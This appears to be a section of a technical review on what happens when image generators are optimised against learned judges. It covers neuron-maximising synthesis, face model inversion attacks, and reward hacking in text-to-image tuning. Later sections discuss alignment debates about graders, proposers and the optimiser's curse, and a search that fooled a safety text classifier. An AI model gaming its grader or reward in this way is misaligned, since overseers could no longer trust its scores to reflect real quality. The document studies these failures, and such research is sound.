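Optimising a generator for a learned judge often gives recognisable pictures, but a high score stops being good evidence that a picture is what it should be. A learned judge is a network whose score stands in for something people care about, such as whether a picture shows a candle or a certain person, or looks good. Although nobody in this section is trying to fool the judge, searching for a high score is nearly the same computation as a latent search for errors. It can therefore end at images that score far higher than people think they should, unless the generator prevents this.

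### Pictures that excite one neuron

An ImageNet classifier has an output neuron for each class, and a high activation means that the classifier favours that class. If a program starts from random pixels and changes them to raise the activation, it usually produces an image that excites the neuron strongly and shows nothing recognisable. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, changed a generator's code y instead:

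maximise Φ_h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

Φ_h is the activation of neuron h, and λ was 0.005. The generator G had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations in one layer of CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet. The resulting images included table lamps, candles and lipsticks with realistic colours and a coherent overall shape.

The generator's range was only part of the reason. Nguyen and colleagues also kept each number in the code between zero and three standard deviations, measured on real photographs, and found that this substantially improved the pictures. They chose their settings by looking for the best images, and found no correlation between a neuron's activation (the score being optimised) and how recognisable its picture was.

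They also checked whether the realism came from the generator or the classifier. They trained new classifiers on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of photographs they had cut into quarters and shuffled, recoloured, or blurred. With the same generator, the search produced shuffled, recoloured, or blurred objects for the altered classes. This is good evidence that the pictures reflect what the classifier learned. It also means that the generator can produce many images unlike any photograph, and that the search will find them if the classifier scores them highly.

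In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to produce recognisable volcanoes and city scenes without a learned generator. They wrote the image as a sum of layers with resolutions from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels and optimised all the layers at once, while shifting the image and adding noise. Optimising the pixels directly produced images that looked like noise, as it usually does. Nguyen and colleagues' generator may therefore have helped in large part by favouring large, smooth structures over fine patterns.

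The search still tended to raise CLIP's score by writing the requested words into the picture, since CLIP also responds to text. Fort and Whitaker had to subtract a score for "Optical Character Recognition" to discourage this.

### Faces that only the classifier recognises

In model inversion, an attacker tries to use a face classifier to recover what a private person looks like. The attacker trains a generator G on public faces, then searches for a code z whose image G(z) the classifier assigns to that person. The search minimises −log P(person | G(z)), usually with a term that keeps the image plausible. It has the same form as Song and colleagues' search for misclassified digits, except that the attacker wants the classifier's label to be correct.

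Peng and colleagues worked out what the generator does to this search. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and J the matrix of derivatives of the generator. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is Jᵀg, and a small step of size η against it changes the image by about

−η·J·Jᵀ·g

This change always lies along the learned manifold, and any part of g at right angles to the manifold has no effect. For the two-pixel classifier sign(x₁ + 10·x₂), the score rises fastest in the direction (1, 10), but the perfect generator (z, 0) can change only x₁, so the 10 has no effect.

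The cosine of the angle between a gradient and the manifold measures how much of the gradient lies along the manifold, with 1 meaning all of it. In the two-pixel case the cosine is 0.10. For two ordinary face classifiers, with the manifold approximated by the decoder of Stable Diffusion's VAE, it was about 0.15 and 0.18, barely more than for a random direction, so only 2% to 3% of the gradient's squared length lay along the manifold. This fits the off-manifold account well, because these classifiers respond mostly to changes that would move an image off the learned manifold.

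The classifier's confidence rose steadily during the search even though the alignment stayed low. The small part of the gradient that remains is enough to reach a high score, and restricting the search to faces doesn't ensure that it finds the right one.

An image made by model inversion often does not look like the person it is meant to show. Researchers usually count an inversion as a success if a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs, also labels the image as that person. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, instead showed Gemini 2.0, a Google model that accepts images, each image beside four real photographs of the person and asked whether they matched. The table gives results from some of their 27 experiments. FFHQ is a collection of portraits from the photo site Flickr, and MetFaces contains faces from works of art.

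| Attack and private photographs | Generator's training faces | Success by second classifier | Success by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IF-GMI, FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IF-GMI, FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLG-MI, CelebA | other CelebA faces | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| PLG-MI, CelebA | FFHQ | 88.7% | 48.5% |

In the first row, the second classifier accepted 95% of the images that Gemini accepted and 90% of those that Gemini rejected, so its verdict is almost no help in identifying who is in the picture. Gemini is also a learned judge, but nobody optimised the images for it, and on real photographs it correctly judged 94% of matching pairs and 96% of non-matching ones. It may be less reliable on generated faces.

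These errors are on images from a learned manifold, so they are evidence that a generative model can produce images that fool classifiers. But that evidence is limited, because the classifiers must choose someone on their list and so give a wrong name to every stranger, real or generated. A control by Ho and colleagues is more informative. They compared faces that Gemini had rejected with photographs of strangers, each paired with a random name from the list. The second classifier assigned 89.0% of the rejected faces to the person the search had aimed for, but gave only 0.9% of the strangers their paired name. The search had found features that two separate classifiers associate with a person but that Gemini did not recognise as that person.

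A different second classifier can also raise the count. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, inverted an adversarially trained face classifier. A standard evaluator recognised the intended person in 43.0% of the images, and an adversarially trained evaluator did so in 90.1% of the same images. They suggest that the standard evaluator misses visible facial structure. The gap is a reason not to treat any one classifier's score, including either of these, as a measure of likeness.

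### Training an image model on a score

Companies and researchers also tune text-to-image models on learned scores. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method in which each round has four steps.

1. The model makes a group of images for one prompt.
2. The judge scores each image.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score and divides by the spread.
4. It adjusts the model's weights to make images with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

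Reward hacking occurs when optimising a generator to please a learned judge raises the judge's score but makes the pictures worse than the original model's by the standard people care about.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tuned Janus-Pro, an openly available image model, with several judges. Tuning on HPS, a score that imitates human preferences, produced vivid, oversaturated pictures that followed the prompt less well. Tuning on an object detector produced simple scenes that had the requested objects in the middle but scored lower for visual quality. With every judge, some pictures had bent tennis rackets, extra limbs or merged bodies.

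Hong and colleagues then gave the judges 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair came from the same prompt, but only one had such a flaw. The table shows how often each judge scored the clean picture higher, counting a tie as half.

| Judge | What it scores | Clean picture preferred |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | human preference | 53% |
| Aesthetic Score | visual appeal | 42% |
| ImageReward | human preference | 68% |
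| Grounding DINO | presence of requested objects | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | quality and match to the prompt | 65% |
| ArtifactReward, by Hong and colleagues | absence of visible flaws | 80% |

HPS did barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, so the tuning did not need to find a rare weak spot in it. These flaws are ordinary mistakes by the judge, more like those of the two-pixel classifier sign(x₁ − 0.2) than the thinly spread errors on Gilmer and colleagues' spheres.

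Tuning did improve the pictures in some ways. On the WISE benchmark, tuning on HPS raised the realism score from 0.36 to 0.45. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised it to 0.58 but lowered the beauty score from 0.61 to 0.55. Optimising a learned score can therefore help for a while, even if the score's flaws matter more as tuning continues.

### A penalty for leaving the original model

The usual protection is to subtract a penalty that grows as the tuned model's distribution p moves away from the original p₀:

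maximise (average score under p) − β·KL(p ‖ p₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible p for a given β is

p(x) = p₀(x)·exp(R(x)/β) / Z

where R(x) is the judge's score for image x and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Guidance in diffusion models reweights images in the same way. If the original model cannot produce an image, the penalty rules it out entirely, but it can allow a very rare image to become common.

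If one image in 10,000 has a flaw that raises its score by 1, and all other images have equal scores, flawed images make up 0.03% of the tuned model's output with β = 1 and 69% with β = 0.1. As with guidance, seeing a flaw often after tuning is weak evidence that the original model often produced it.

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, found that the penalty mainly slowed the problem. When runs with and without it reached similar scores, they had similar faults. This is roughly what one would expect if the penalty limits the score without making a high score more trustworthy. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) likewise describes a penalty and other limits on each update as delaying reward hacking. Without them, late in tuning, people appeared in pictures whose prompts didn't include any, and photographs drifted towards an animated style.

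He and colleagues object that the penalty also holds back useful learning. They apply it only to the roughly 10% of images that the judge being optimised ranks much higher than two other judges do, and report that this is enough to prevent reward hacking. The method depends on the judges making different mistakes. Hong and colleagues' table gives some reason to doubt that they do, since none of the existing judges was good at detecting malformed objects. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, adding a second score to the tuning reduced and delayed the faults, but they still returned after long training.

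Searching over the starting noise of an unmodified diffusion model gives direct evidence about the original learned manifold, which these tuning results do not, because tuning changes the generator. *MIRA* (2025) reports that such a search often produces high-contrast, oversaturated or unnatural images with high scores. In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), a search for a higher aesthetic score steadily lowered two other scores that it was not optimising. A penalty that kept the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise prevented this decline and gave the best results on all three scores.

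Ordinary diffusion models can therefore produce images that score highly with a learned judge without being good. Staying in the typical region seems to help, but it may not be enough, because *MIRA* also proves that keeping two noise vectors close does not keep their images close.

### Sampling a concept and searching for its maximum

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, have drawn opposite lessons from image models. An older worry in the field was that any written list of human values would leave something out, and that a powerful system would then sacrifice whatever was missing. The researcher Katja Grace has pointed out that image generators easily produce realistic faces. A programmer writing rules for drawing faces might forget the nostrils, but a model trained on photographs includes them, so perhaps a system could learn human values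 as completely.

Zack Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, replies that a function can be right on nearly all natural inputs and still be unsafe as the target of an enormous search. Drawing a face from a generator is only sampling, but looking for the image a face judge rates highest is a search, and it may end at an image unlike those the judge was trained on.

The image evidence tests this distinction fairly directly. Optimised samples support Davis, while ordinary samples mostly support Grace, although Rafi and colleagues' detectors could often tell generated faces from real ones by the positions of their features alone. The case closest to the old worry is Liang and colleagues' tuning of Stable Diffusion 3.5 on GenEval, a program that checks whether a picture contains what the prompt specified. The model's score rose from 0.20 to 0.98, but this kind of tuning often led to pictures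 with missing backgrounds. GenEval doesn't check for a background, so optimising for the GenEval score removed something the original model had learned to include.

FAR.AI makes a similar distinction in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It sees a high risk that a system will exploit the model guiding its training when the system learns from a learned reward, and a low to medium risk when it imitates demonstrations. These ratings are the organisation's judgement, not measurements.

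### Can better training remove the loopholes?

How much this matters depends on whether judges can be made robust. Davis quotes a 2018 exchange about this between the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected functions learned by gradient descent to keep "weird squiggles", inputs that look typical of the training data but don't get the intended label. He did not think more computing power alone would remove them before people tried to build human-level AI. Christiano's best guess was that classifying every altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them, and that with enough of both, adversarial training would probably work.

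Davis tentatively leans towards Christiano's view. Attacks that change an adversarially trained digit classifier's answer tend to make changes that people can understand, such as deleting part of a 9's loop to make a 7 or a 4. Davis also cites Gaziv and colleagues' finding that pictures designed to fool robust networks change people's answers too. On this view, the squiggles come from learnable but fragile features and from high-dimensional geometry, and better methods could remove them.

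The evidence does not settle the disagreement. Song and colleagues searched a generative model's latent space and found digits that people could read but that fooled an adversarially trained classifier, so robustness to small pixel changes did not remove the errors on a learned manifold. But Christiano's claim is about networks with enough capacity and data, and a small network's failure doesn't refute it. According to Fort and Whitaker, dedicated methods have improved robustness on small datasets, but no method has solved the problem at scale.

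Wei Dai, commenting on Davis's essay, objected that adversarial training may fix individual failures without fixing their cause. Such training needs correct labels and a description of what the attacker can do. For images, researchers meet these requirements by assuming that the label stays the same and limiting the size of the change. Neither step works for a superintelligent system searching for actions that a judge will approve, because the right answer for a strange new situation is unknown and the search has no obvious limit. Asking people for the right answer is slow, and Dai reads Gaziv and colleagues' result as a sign that human judgement may also have adversarial inputs.

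Another commenter answered that large vision models already rely on shape, as people do, much more than earlier networks did. Dai replied that it was unclear whether size alone had caused this, and that other mismatches might remain. Image experiments can test how a network's errors change with its size, but not Dai's main point, because the people running them can nearly always tell what a picture shows.

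### Designs that reward finding the errors

Some alignment researchers argue against any design in which one part of an AI system proposes plans solely to get a high grade from another part. This design rewards the proposer for finding plans that the grader overrates, and a more capable proposer will find more of them. A smarter grader would still be in conflict with the proposer. These researchers propose building systems that pursue the outcome itself, and using grades, if at all, only to teach them to do so.

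The argument rests partly on the "optimiser's curse", the tendency for the highest-rated option to be overrated. Suppose all plans are equally good and the grader's errors follow a standard normal distribution. The top-rated of 10 plans is then overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, the top-rated of 1,000 by 3.2, and the top-rated of a million by 4.9. A search that follows the grader's gradient can find large errors much faster.

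The image results support the part of the argument about search, since optimising a score repeatedly led to pictures that the judge overrated. They are much weaker evidence about an AI system's aims. Tuning makes some pictures more likely but doesn't give the image model a plan to raise its score. Searching the noise of a fixed generator is closer to the design under criticism, because the program uses the judge to score every picture. But it chooses among images, not actions in the world, and an oversaturated picture does little harm.

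A generator could also serve as a second check by rejecting any input to which it assigns low probability. One group working on text classifiers tried this around 2021 and 2022, looking for realistic text that a classifier would wrongly pass as free of descriptions of injury. With a small generator and a poorly chosen threshold, their search often fooled both networks, finding strings of seemingly random words that the generator rated as probable and the classifier rated as safe. An image generator that can produce only faces is harder to fool in this way, but the quality of its learned manifold still matters. In Ho and colleagues' experiments with the same attack and face classifier, replacing the generator trained on Flickr portraits with one trained on artworks cut the share of faces that Gemini recognised from 34.5% to 1.6%, while the second classifier still accepted 72.5%.
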